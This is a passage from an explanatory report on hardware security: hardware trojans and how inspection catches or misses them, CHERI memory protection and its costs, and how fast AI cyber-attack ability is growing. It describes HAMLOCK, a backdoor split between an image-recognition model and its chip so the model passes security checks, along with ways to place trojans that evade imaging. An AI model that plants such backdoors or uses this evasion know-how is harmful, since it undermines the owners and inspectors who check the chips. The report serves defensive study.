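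A mathematical attack also works against every device that uses the algorithm, and there is no bug to patch. Updatable firmware helps here too, though fixed circuits are usually faster. Designers can require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. This makes signatures longer and slower to check, but that is a smaller burden than replacing a chip whose only algorithm has failed.

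## Can anyone check that a manufactured chip matches its published design?

Proofs, leakage contracts and laser tests help an owner only if the chip in the machine matches the design that people checked. lowRISC's proof of Ibex applies to the RTL. If a compromised design tool or a worker at the foundry that makes the chip alters a few of its circuits, the proof still holds for the RTL but not for that chip.

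Researchers can compare images of a small chip with its layout closely enough to catch most changes. But the process destroys the chip, and an attacker who knows the method can choose changes that don't show up in the images. Owners who want to keep using their chips can only do a much rougher check.

### Where trojans enter and what they do

The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* groups trojans by who or what could insert them: a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, the company's own design team, a design tool, the foundry, or someone in the distribution chain. The entry point determines where a defender has to look. Readers of an open design may find a supplier's trojan in the RTL, but a foundry's trojan may exist only in the masks and the silicon.

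Some Trojans are always active, while others do nothing until a rare event occurs, such as an unusual sequence of internal states or the end of a long count. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) lists leaking data, overriding control, shutting the chip down and slowly degrading its performance as possible effects.

Rare triggers defeat ordinary testing, because random inputs almost never set them off. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, warn that testing after manufacture can miss trojans for this reason. But circuits that wait for a rare event take up space. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues note that inspection catches trojans made large by the extra logic that hides them from tests, while testing catches trojans that are small because they are always on and need no such logic. To escape both, an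 attacker needs a trojan that is small and rarely active.

### Two demonstrations, and the evidence outside the laboratory

Researchers have shown that such trojans are possible. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) extended work from 2013 on trojans that alter only dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The wiring looks correct, so the trojans resist close optical inspection and comparison with a trusted chip. The researchers tried them on two designs, one derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors.

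The second demonstration, A2, comes from the paper by Yang and colleagues and needs only one tiny added component. Communications of the ACM's *Are Computer Chips the New Security Threat?* reports that the team had 100 chips made and that the trojan worked at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Rice SIMS's *Malicious Hardware* adds that the team tested it in a complete processor, the OR1200. The OR1200's source is open, but that did not protect it, because an attacker at the foundry can add the trojan to the finished layout.

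There is little evidence that anyone has sabotaged a commercial chip in these ways. In 2014 Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice, and Communications of the ACM found no sign of anyone using A2's approach outside the laboratory. Rice SIMS does cite a University of Cambridge report of trojans in commercial chips, which concerned a reprogrammable chip with military uses. The manufacturer rejected the claim, and other specialists questioned whether the hidden feature was malicious.

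Tampering and fraud after manufacture are better documented. The computer scientist Abhi Shelat told Communications of the ACM that there is evidence of sophisticated organisations intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer and fitting implants. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes how, after a batch of products failed, Huang opened a set of memory cards all labelled with the same brand and capacity. The chips inside varied widely, and some cards were probably unauthorised copies.

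The lack of known foundry trojans is only weak reassurance, because hardly anyone looks for them. Milos Prvulovic of Georgia Tech thought that an attack like A2 was unlikely to appear soon, but that if it did, "we almost certainly wouldn't know about it". He also thought that a chip company caught in such an attack would probably go out of business. That risk gives foundries a strong reason to guard against sabotage by their own staff, and it makes even occasional inspections a useful deterrent.

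### Comparing chips with their layouts

The best public test of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. It used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean newer and denser circuits. The chips consist mostly of standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each do a simple job such as combining two bits.

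Moos had designed the chips during doctoral research, so the team had both the layouts and the silicon. They couldn't insert trojans into finished chips, so a red team altered the layouts instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. This created the same kind of mismatch a dishonest foundry would cause. The red team made ten changes to each chip's layout, simulating four added cells and six replaced ones. The blue team had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

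The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, then photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope. Software lined up the images with the layout and checked whether each cell looked like others of its type.

| Generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
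| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. On the 28-nanometre chip, the software flagged 367 cells, only seven of which had been changed, but that is few enough for an analyst to check by hand. Dust and debris caused 161 of the study's 517 false alarms, so a cleaner laboratory would reduce them.

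The chips were small, though. The team examined just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip, and imaging took about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need 25 days to image a security chip measuring 4 millimetres on each side, and about 20 months to image a server processor of 400 square millimetres. The most advanced processors also have much finer features than any chip in the study.

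If the foundry altered the masks, every chip made from them has the same trojan, so inspectors can look for it by destroying a few chips. Sampling works badly if someone swaps individual chips later. If one chip in 100 is a fake, an inspector who takes apart ten of them has a 10% chance of finding it.

### Changes that the images can't show

The red team put its changes in random places, whereas a skilled attacker would look for cells that resemble each other. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to test how much that matters. They compared cells by their vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they combined images of 50 examples to reduce the effect of dust and blur, and recorded where the vias are. They then scored how well the vias of two different cells line up. Two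 cells with 16 vias between them, 12 of which match, score 0.75. A score of 1 means that the via patterns are the same.

They found all 40 of the original changes with this method. It also produced fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but more on the 65-nanometre one, where bright spots in the images looked like vias.

But some cells that do different jobs have the same vias. The 28-nanometre library, the foundry's collection of cells, had five such pairs. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though its closest pair had a similarity score of 0.97. In most of the closest pairs, one cell gives a 1 wherever the other gives a 0. Average similarity was also higher at 28 nanometres, at about 0.5 compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the older generations. Sharper images of the same layer won't distinguish cells with identical vias, although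 the three cells that Puschner and colleagues missed had suggested that better microscopes might solve the problem.

Dorschel and colleagues made a handful of such swaps in layouts of Ibex, which disabled its check on which programs may use privileged resources. They didn't manufacture the chips. This trojan is always on, so a test program that tried a forbidden access would expose it. Adding a rare trigger would require many more changes, which would give inspectors more to find.

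As a defence, the researchers told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical 28-nanometre pairs. The resulting chip was only 0.013% larger and used only 0.022% more power, and its timing changed by only 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer match any cell that belongs in the design. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to design libraries in which no two cell types have the same via pattern.

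Designers can also make the rest of the layout harder to tamper with. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a competition in which four teams totaling 23 designers repaired weaknesses in layouts before manufacture, while three experts acted as attackers.

These results cover only attackers who swap one cell for another from the same library. Dorschel and colleagues exclude changes to dopants and to the manufacturing process. Electron microscopes can reveal differences in dopants, so the 2013 trojans are detectable in principle, but the researchers expect imaging a whole chip this way to be costly and difficult. The blue team's images also showed only the lowest layers, so they don't verify the wiring above.

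Measuring a chip's power use or timing leaves it intact but is much less sensitive. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), it typically misses trojans more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the chip. On a chip with 10 million gates, a trojan would typically need at least 1,000 to 10,000 gates to be detected, far more than the swaps in Ibex.

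### Near-perfect scores on small circuits

Many of the high detection rates in the research literature come from software that examines netlists. It can catch a trojan from a supplier or a compromised design tool before manufacture, but not one that the foundry adds. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on a contest's hidden test cases, both for netlists with trojans and for clean ones.

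Such scores may not carry over to commercial chips. Many tests use older circuits with thousands of gates, and the largest examples in Trust-Hub, a standard collection of trojans, have tens of thousands. Commercial netlists have tens to hundreds of millions of cells, according to Popryho and colleagues. They therefore generated harmless trojan-like patterns in larger designs, the largest with 1.8 million nodes and 9.7 million connections. Leading machine-learning detectors failed to find these patterns.

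False alarms make a trojan harder to find on a larger chip. Suppose a detector finds every gate of a 20-gate trojan but also wrongly flags 1% of the other gates. On a 10,000-gate benchmark, an engineer would have about 120 gates to check. On a chip with 10 million gates, the engineer would have about 100,000.

Popryho and colleagues deliberately made their test hard by training their system to prefer placements that are difficult to detect. A real attacker would have the same aim, so the result is a better guide than the contest scores to how these detectors would perform against a careful opponent. An attacker with less time might still make mistakes that the detectors catch.

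### Letting owners look for themselves

Huang's infrared photographs are meant to let an owner check the chip inside a particular device, whereas a laboratory inspects a sample. The photographs use wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, where the signal is about 100 times fainter than with visible light, so the photographer needs a strong lamp and an exposure of several seconds. The chip can stay on its circuit board if its packaging leaves the back of the silicon exposed.

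The wavelength of infrared light limits the detail in a photograph to about one micrometre. A logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so it covers roughly one pixel. At 130 nanometres, the gates are large enough that there is a reasonable chance of counting all of them, according to bunnie studios, but this isn't possible on Baochip, a 22-nanometre chip. Infrared photographs would not reveal a change in dopants.

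Huang has built an automated microscope that photographs a whole chip in minutes. X-ray ptychography can show individual transistors without damaging the chip, but it needs a light source the size of a building and takes about three hours to image 20 cubic micrometres. Huang plans for a few people with automated machines to publish reference images, which everyone else can compare with pictures from cheaper cameras.

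To catch smaller changes, Huang would combine the photographs with an electrical test. Most chips contain a scan chain, a test path that lets engineers load a pattern into the chip's registers, run the gates on it and read out the result. A trojan could detect the test and return correct results until it ends, but this would take extra logic, and the photographs limit how much can be added. Huang estimates that the test must be complicated enough that evading it takes dozens of extra gates at 22 nanometres, and perhaps hundreds in the most advanced chips.

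Owners can seldom run such a test today. Manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before selling the chip, because an attacker could use it to read out secrets. Huang suggests letting the owner run the test once and then disable the chain permanently. Even then, the result would be probabilistic, and Huang has not yet found a formal proof of how much logic could escape both checks.

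Hidden memory is a simpler case. An attacker could add a few kilobytes of memory to a chip like Baochip without making it noticeably larger, and software couldn't find that memory if it responds only to a secret sequence. An infrared photograph would expose it, because even the smallest memory block is easily large enough to see, according to bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*. Someone with special access at the foundry might still squeeze an extra row into an existing block. Huang first calls the chance of detecting that at 22 nanometres a coin toss, then calls the row "probably detectable". A row could hold a few dozen bytes, enough for a copy of an encryption key, though the attacker would also have to hide the logic that uses it.

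Baochip's published source doesn't cover everything in the photograph. The chip shares its masks with a product from Crossbar, which paid for them. Crowd Supply explains that Baochip's version contains "dead silicon", circuitry for Crossbar's product that the factory has switched off. This circuitry includes an Arm processor whose design is closed, and owners have to trust that it is off.

Huang's earlier device, Precursor, avoids some of these problems by using an FPGA. Owners compile the processor themselves and load it onto the chip, so a foundry can't easily know in advance which circuits will handle the secrets. Crowd Supply puts Precursor's price at about $600, compared with about $9 for a board with a Baochip.

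### Why a published layout would help

Inspectors have traditionally compared a suspect chip with a trusted "golden" chip, but if a foundry has altered the masks, it may never have made an unaltered one. Comparing the chip with the designers' layout avoids that problem, and publishing the layout lets any laboratory do the comparison without the manufacturer's permission. Dorschel and colleagues found the weakness in the cell libraries because Puschner and colleagues had published their images, code and simplified layouts.

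The layout itself must also be free of trojans. Puschner and Dorschel both assume that the design was clean when it left the designers. If a compromised tool had put a trojan in the layout, the chip would match it and pass. Connecting a proof about the RTL to the silicon therefore takes three comparisons: the RTL with the netlist, the netlist with the layout, and the layout with the chip. An outsider needs the RTL, netlist and layout files to make all three.

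Foundries are the main obstacle, because their licences forbid customers to publish the process design kit, which contains the cells, memory blocks and rules for the foundry's factory. Open kits exist for 130- and 180-nanometre chips, where infrared inspection also works best. The chips that outsiders can check most thoroughly will be slow for some time. A 130-nanometre chip might run at a few dozen megahertz, compared with 350 for Baochip's main processor. Huang expects foundries to open up the 22- and 28-nanometre generations somewhat over the next decade, and thinks fully open chips could take more than a decade to become commercially competitive.

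Dorschel and colleagues learned from the photographs what each cell looks like, without the foundry's drawings. So a company could perhaps compromise by publishing only the type and position of every cell, if the foundry agreed. Outsiders could then check the cells but not the wiring.

Shelat has worked on chips that prove each result correct as they compute it, which would remove the need for inspection. So far the method suits only a limited class of circuits, and Shelat admits that the gap between theory and practice is still formidable.

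### What AI changes

AI doesn't remove the hardest part of planting a trojan, which is getting access to the supply chain. HAMLOCK, a recent attack developed by researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida, splits a backdoor between an image-recognition model and the chip that runs it, so that the model alone passes security checks. In their tests, the simplest version worked every time and added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area. But the attacker still needs access to the chip's design or manufacture and detailed knowledge of the model, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*.

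But some of that access runs over computer networks. Dorschel and colleagues note that an attacker could intercept layout files on their way to the foundry or break into the portal that receives them. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's simulated company network suggest such intrusions are becoming cheap. A chip company's network may be better defended, but its layout files now need protection from many more attackers than the few states that could once afford such an operation. The researchers recommend starting with authenticated file transfers, strict access controls and records of every change, all of which cost much less than microscopes.

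AI may also help attackers design trojans. Popryho and colleagues used a language model to suggest ideas for their harmless test patterns, though people reviewed the suggestions and other software placed them. An attacker with the same skills could get similar help, but would still have to fit the result into a particular chip without disturbing it before production starts.

AI should help defenders too, since it can sort false alarms and compare millions of cells. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum hoped machine learning would catch the three changes they had missed, but Dorschel and colleagues caught them with fairly simple geometry. No model can recover a difference that the image doesn't contain. Better rules for choosing cells may help inspectors more than better models would.

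Time helps defenders find hardware trojans, unlike with bugs in a published design. A buyer who keeps a few chips from each batch can examine them again years later with better microscopes and software, and the attacker can't go back and remove the trojan.

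## What does it cost to adopt such hardware, and how long does it take?

Leaving a few look-alike cells out of a chip costs almost nothing. Adding CHERI costs considerably more because the chip needs extra circuits, programs run more slowly and use more memory, and programmers have to adapt some of their code. The manufacturer also has to pay for design, checking and masks before it sells any chips.

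### Chip area

CHERIoT added 33,000 to 34,000 gates to the Ibex core in two studies, but the percentage increases differ widely because the studies started from versions of different sizes. *CHERIoT* (Amar, Chisnall and colleagues, 2023) started from a very small version with about 27,000 gates. Full CHERIoT protection, including a circuit that sweeps memory for old pointers, more than doubled that to 61,000. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (Riedel, van der Maas and colleagues, 2025) started from a fuller version with 57,000 gates and ended with 90,000, an increase of 57%.

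Riedel and colleagues, who work at lowRISC, also estimated the effect on a complete chip, OpenTitan's Earl Grey. It has about 2.06 million gates of logic, so adding 33,000 gates increases the logic by 1.6%. Memory takes up about half of the chip, so the increase in total area is 0.8%. The extra bits that mark valid capabilities and freed memory add another 0.2%, for a total of about 1%.

CHERI adds a smaller share to Earl Grey than it would to a simple chip for a connected gadget, because encryption and other security circuits take up 63% of Earl Grey's logic. The processor is a larger share of the simpler chip, but Amar and colleagues expect a CHERIoT core to occupy well under 10% of it. Even at 10%, the circuits CHERIoT adds to the core would take up less than 6% of the chip. Many manufacturers would otherwise include conventional memory protection, which brought the same small core to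 56,000 gates. For them, choosing CHERIoT instead would add about 1% to the chip.

CHERI adds proportionally less circuitry to large processors because they already have so much. Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023) report in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* that CHERI added less than 6% to the area of Morello's processor cores and their caches.

### Speed and memory

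Amar and colleagues measured CHERIoT's speed with CoreMark, a standard test for small processors. Capabilities slowed the Ibex version by 13%, mainly because its connection to memory carries 32 bits at a time, so each capability needs two transfers. Adding the check for pointers to freed memory raised the slowdown to more than 20%. On Flute, a larger core with a wider connection to memory, the slowdown was about 6%, and the check didn't increase it because it fitted into the existing pipeline. Two known compiler bugs inflated all of these figures.

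Arm had only 12 months to build Morello, so it added CHERI to an existing processor without redesigning the rest. Watson and colleagues used SPECint 2006, a standard set of test programs, to try to separate the slowdown caused by CHERI from the slowdown caused by the short schedule. The first figure below comes from *Initial results*, a web page from the same project, whose other figures differ slightly from those in their report.

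| What the team tested | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as built, with full protection | 28.01% |
| Morello as built, with a workaround for its branch predictor | 15.17% |
| The same, plus a fix for one slow check when storing data | 7.72% |
| The same, plus longer queues for data waiting to be stored | 6.28% |
| Estimate for an optimised future design | 2.2% to 3.2% |

The first result is for fully protected programs running on Arm's chip. The workaround gives up some protection, and the hardware fixes exist only on reconfigurable chips. For the last row, the team ran ordinary unprotected code with its pointers padded to the size of capabilities. That is a sensible way to estimate the slowdown that no redesign can remove, but nobody has built a processor that keeps the slowdown that low. An operator with 1,000 fully busy servers would need about 30 more to make up for a 3% slowdown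 and 280 more for a 28% one.

Larger pointers slow programs down because they fill the caches faster. Suppose each entry in a list holds two pointers and an eight-byte number. On an ordinary 64-bit computer the entry takes 24 bytes. With 16-byte capabilities it takes 48 rather than 40, because capabilities must start at multiples of 16 bytes. A cache that held 1,000 entries now holds 500, so the processor reads from main memory more often. A photograph contains almost no pointers, so it takes up about the same space as before.

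The slowdown depends on the program. Sun, Singer and Wang (2025), in *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, ran 20 applications on Morello, including a database, a JavaScript engine and a program that runs language models. Running times ranged from almost unchanged to 1.65 times the original, and increased most for programs that use many pointers and access memory heavily.

### The price of stopping use after free

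Protecting against pointers to freed memory also slows programs. *PICASSO* (2026), which relies on numbered allocations, reports an average slowdown of 5% on SPEC programs. Cornucopia, an older quarantine-and-sweep design, slowed them by 11%.

Some programs fare much worse than the averages. One is omnetpp, which simulates a computer network and constantly frees memory. Cornucopia swept memory 2,792 times while omnetpp ran and slowed it by 268%, or by 90% when a second processor core could do the sweeping. PICASSO needed only 76 sweeps and slowed omnetpp by 38%, but the program's memory use rose by as much as 80% during a sweep.

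Quarantine adds overhead even when no sweep takes place. *CHERI-D* (2026) found much more pressure on the caches in a small program that allocated and freed 31-byte objects 100,000 times without triggering a sweep. A program normally reuses memory it has just freed, which is probably still in the cache, but while that memory is in quarantine the program has to use other memory.

Designers can avoid some of this slowdown by adding circuitry. *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (2026) describes a newer design that adds about 5% to the logic and 9% to the registers of a CHERI processor on a reconfigurable chip. Manufacturers will have to choose between a larger chip and slower programs. Companies that sell to cost-conscious buyers may be tempted to leave out temporal safety, but that would be a mistake because CHERI blocks far fewer kernel flaws without it.

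### Changing the software

Most C and C++ code needs no changes, because the compiler turns ordinary pointers into capabilities. Capabilities Limited (2021), a company that develops CHERI software, adapted about six million lines of desktop software by changing roughly 1,600 of them (0.026%). Jenkinson (2024), from the same company, reports changing 118 of the 139,804 lines in the web server nginx and puts the usual range at 0.10% to 0.25%, or 1,000 to 2,500 lines per million. Existing code for small devices can need even fewer changes. In *Sonata*, van der Maas (2025) lists 147,000 lines of embedded network code that needed no modification, though the team wrote 6,000 lines to wrap it.

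Finding the lines that need changing also takes time, which line counts don't measure. Davis (2026), in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*, says that porting the Chromium browser, with more than 40 million lines, to basic functionality took about 18 person-months, or less than a week's work for Chromium's security team of around 100 full-time staff. The FreeBSD kernel took seven months, according to Li and colleagues, and device drivers often needed changes to only a couple of lines. Rewriting the same code in a safe language would take far longer.

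These ports don't always deliver the full protection. Nginx asks the operating system for large blocks of memory and divides them up itself. Unless someone changes Nginx's code to narrow each pointer's bounds, a pointer to one small piece may reach the whole block. Jenkinson's 118 lines don't include those changes, or the changes needed to protect one field of an object from an overflow in another.

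Testing also adds to the cost. A program may have overrun a buffer harmlessly for years, but on a CHERI processor the overrun crashes it. The company needs tests that find such bugs before its customers do. Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, reports on a 12-month evaluation in the defence sector and argues that suppliers need several realistic, long-term studies before they decide to invest.

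### Costs that come before the first sale

Some costs are the same whether a company makes a thousand chips or a hundred million. Verification is a large one, since it takes about half of a custom chip team's project time. Proving just the architecture of Morello took 64 person-months, including work on the models, tools and tests.

Masks are another fixed cost, which Baochip avoided by sharing Crossbar's. Volume matters because fixed costs are spread across every chip in a run. If design, verification, certification and masks cost $10 million, they add $1,000 to each chip in a run of 10,000 but only $1 to each in a run of 10 million. The actual total varies widely and is highest for the newest manufacturing processes.

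Open designs let companies share these costs. Anyone who uses Ibex unchanged can reuse lowRISC's proof, and Caliptra's developers are adapting OpenTitan components. A company that modifies the design loses some of the savings.

Certification, in which an accredited laboratory checks a product against a security standard, can also discourage change. A certificate normally applies to one version, so new hardware or software may need a new evaluation. Designers can reduce the repeat work by involving the laboratory early. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes plans to test OpenTitan designs before and after manufacture, aiming for the highest assurance levels.

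### OpenTitan took seven years to reach a laptop

OpenTitan is the best guide to how long an open security chip takes to reach customers. The project launched publicly in 2019 with about 2,500 code changes. By March 2026 it had more than 29,200 from over 275 contributors, according to Google. lowRISC's *Featured News* reports that OpenTitan became commercially available in February 2024 and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Nuvoton announced a Chromebook security chip that May. Production with Google followed in February 2025, according to lowRISC, and Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale in March 2026.

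Google said that month that it was preparing the chip for its data centres and expected to finish later in the year. Its progress since then is unclear. lowRISC's *News* page already listed data centres among the places where OpenTitan was in production. But in July, lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) mentioned only Chromebooks when describing where the chip was shipping, which suggests that the data centre deployment was unfinished.

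The project took seven years, a long time given Google's support, but the team had to work out how to develop a commercial chip in public as well as design it. Memory tagging took almost as long to go from Arm's first specification to Apple's closed version on the iPhone.

The first OpenTitan chip does not contain CHERI, and it does not protect against memory-safety bugs in a Chromebook's browser, which runs on a different processor. The second generation, Earl Grey 2, will add CHERI to the security chip itself. lowRISC says a newer manufacturing process and smaller components will keep the chip about the same size, even with hardware for encryption that should resist quantum computers. CHERI will be optional, so customers can keep using their certified software.

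lowRISC expects design work to continue through the first half of 2027. OpenTitan describes its roadmap dates as proposals, with most features complete by the end of 2026 and mature in 2027. The first generation took 25 months to get from commercial availability to Chromebooks in shops. If the second takes as long after its design is finished, devices would appear around the middle of 2029. A team that has done it once may be faster, and lowRISC has given no date for products.

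lowRISC acknowledges that software on a root of trust is small and heavily tested, so it already resists attack fairly well. CHERI would do more good on the main processor, where the software is much larger.

### Where CHERI stands

CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) finds that most organisations using CHERI are still evaluating it, building prototypes or running early pilots. Software is maturing faster than hardware, and most users rely on reconfigurable chips, prototypes or development boards. The Alliance promotes CHERI, so it is unlikely to overstate the shortage of hardware.

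SCI Semiconductor, a British company, is closest to selling a CHERI chip in volume. A CHERIoT (2023) poster gave 2024 as the target for the first chips. EEJournal later reported that the company's first microcontroller, ICENI, would be available in the second half of 2025. In November 2025 the CHERIoT (2025) project said the first chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would begin in 2026. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) showed a working chip in March 2026, running at up to 250 megahertz. A co-founder of SCI wrote that post, and David Chisnall, one of CHERIoT's designers, works for the company. A delay of more than a year is ordinary for a new chip, but buyers planning around CHERI should allow for it.

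ICENI is a microcontroller, and people who want to run Linux or a browser need a larger processor. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026) gives an interim list of five obstacles, starting with the lack of chips, including ones that can run Linux. The others are standards and the supply chain, Linux support, a shortage of example uses, and fragmented developer tools. Morello can run large programs, but Arm made it as a research prototype in limited numbers. Davis expected several companies to send 64-bit RISC-V designs with CHERI for manufacture soon, but thought the first chips might be too modest for a program like Chromium.

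Standardisation is nearly complete for the basic features. RISC-V International (2024) labels its CHERI draft "Stable", meaning it expects only limited change. But the feature that lets one machine safely run several operating systems, which cloud providers depend on, is still experimental. ServeTheHome describes the CHERI base as still in development, unlike four base ISAs that RISC-V International has ratified. The CHERIoT project has not changed its own ISA since December 2024 and plans to move to the common standard in version 2.0 without making programmers rewrite their source code.

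Adapting operating systems also takes time. Davis's team plans to add CHERI support to the main version of FreeBSD in stages. The last stage, planned for between March and June 2027, would protect applications against reuse of freed memory. At the end of January 2026, the team had a kernel that compiled but was untested.

Public money has paid for much of this. According to the UK government's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research*, its Digital Security by Design programme funded the prototype hardware and helped companies and researchers use it. The government also funds Davis's work and the adoption study that Finney leads. A November 2025 headline in lowRISC's *Featured News* puts the latest backing from UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, at £21 million. Such grants can produce chips and software, but the Alliance still lists weak commercial demand among the main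 barriers.

### Why companies hesitate

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, set out the obstacles to adoption in a March 2026 talk (Whitehouse 2026, *CHERI*). They include incentives, availability, the cost of components, test coverage, the availability and quality of tools, and transparency, meaning how well buyers can judge what is inside a product. Whitehouse also wants supporters to measure CHERI's costs and returns, since good intentions will not persuade a finance department.

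Incentives may be the hardest to change. Suppose a protected chip adds 20 cents to the cost of a camera, and a company pays $200,000 to put it in a million cameras. If the chip prevents a break-in that would have cost the cameras' owners $1 million, society gains, but the company gets nothing back unless customers pay more for safer cameras or the law makes it responsible for the damage. Many customers can't tell which camera is safer.

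Manufacturers could recover some of the money in other ways. Whitehouse's list of benefits to measure includes fewer patches to write, lower compliance and liability costs, and products that stay in use longer. The savings on patches could grow as AI finds more bugs. A company using CHERI might still have to fix every bug, but it could follow its normal schedule for those that can only crash the device.

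Regulation can move more of the cost of insecure products onto manufacturers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components, and SCI Semiconductor (2025) notes that manufacturers must report vulnerabilities to the authorities from September 2026. Most of the Act's other requirements are due to apply from December 2027. The Act does not require any particular kind of chip. SCI, which has a commercial interest because it sells CHERI, presents it as a head start on compliance. Hardware that limits the damage from a bug would plausibly help, but a manufacturer could also comply with better testing, safer languages and prompt updates, and many will find those cheaper at first.

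Procurement could be more direct. Chip makers are waiting for customers, who are themselves waiting for chips and tools. A government that committed to buying protected devices for defence or telecoms, as the Alliance recommends, would give manufacturers more units over which to spread their fixed costs. In the earlier example, an order for a million chips would bring the fixed cost down to $10 per chip. If a government required protected devices before suppliers had chips to sell, it would mostly end up granting exemptions, so it would do better to announce a date several years ahead.

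### How long old machines stay in use

Even if every new machine had protective hardware, owners would keep using the old ones. The table gives rough service lives and the time it would take to replace half the machines, assuming owners replace them at a steady rate.

| Equipment | Rough service life | Half replaced after |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 3 to 5 years | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Servers | 4 to 6 years | 2 to 3 years |
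| Cars | 15 to 20 years | 7.5 to 10 years |
| Industrial controllers | 15 to 25 years | 7.5 to 12.5 years |

Protecting all servers takes a full replacement cycle, starting when every new machine has the protection, and that is years after the first chip goes on sale. If only a fifth of new servers had it, only a fifth of all servers would be protected once the whole fleet had been replaced.

Phones are the easiest case, because a few companies choose the chips for most of them and people replace them often. Factories, power stations and water companies are much harder. Replacing a controller may mean stopping the process it runs and certifying the system again, so operators prefer to leave working equipment alone. The CHERI Alliance considers embedded systems and critical infrastructure among the best early markets, partly because their products need support for so long. An unprotected controller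 installed in 2027 could still be running in the 2040s.

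## Can defensive hardware spread faster than AI attack improves?

A controller that stays in service until the 2040s will face attackers using many generations of newer AI models. Attackers can switch to a better model the day it comes out, while a better processor protects only people who have bought a new machine. AI is already helping engineers design chips and prove them correct much faster, but it does little to make owners replace their equipment sooner.

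### How fast attack tools improve

AISI tracks attack ability by estimating how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete. For example, it found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

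Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and found that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks.

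Over three years, the length of task that models can complete grows about 23-fold if it doubles every eight months, about 80-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months, and about 200-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. On the eight-month trend, models would take three years to go from 16-minute tasks to six-hour tasks. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview was already completing all six of AISI's longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt.

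AISI has only six long tasks, and for some of them it used experts' estimates of how long they take instead of timing anyone. The exercises are also self-contained, with no security team watching. On the other hand, AISI capped the number of tokens each model could use, and without the cap the success rates were too high to calculate a trend. The figures are good evidence of rapid improvement but don't reliably indicate how many more break-ins to expect.

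Criminals get these abilities through open-weight models, which are four to seven months behind the frontier according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Price is not much of an obstacle either. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

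### The falling price of a proof

Defenders have an advantage because a proof or a hardware rule can rule out every bug of a certain kind at once, while an attacker has to find each bug separately. Until recently, though, proofs took so much work that few people could use them.

seL4, the operating system core that held out against DARPA's Red Team, is the classic example. Klein (2009) described it as the first complete, general-purpose kernel with a formal proof that the code always follows its specification. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand to cover 7,500 lines of C, and left out another 1,200 lines of assembly and boot code. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years altogether.

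Extending the proofs is still slow. The specialist company Proofcraft proved seL4 correct on 64-bit Arm processors in April 2024 and proved its integrity in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced a proof of confidentiality, which shows that a program can't learn information it has no right to (Proofcraft, 2026).

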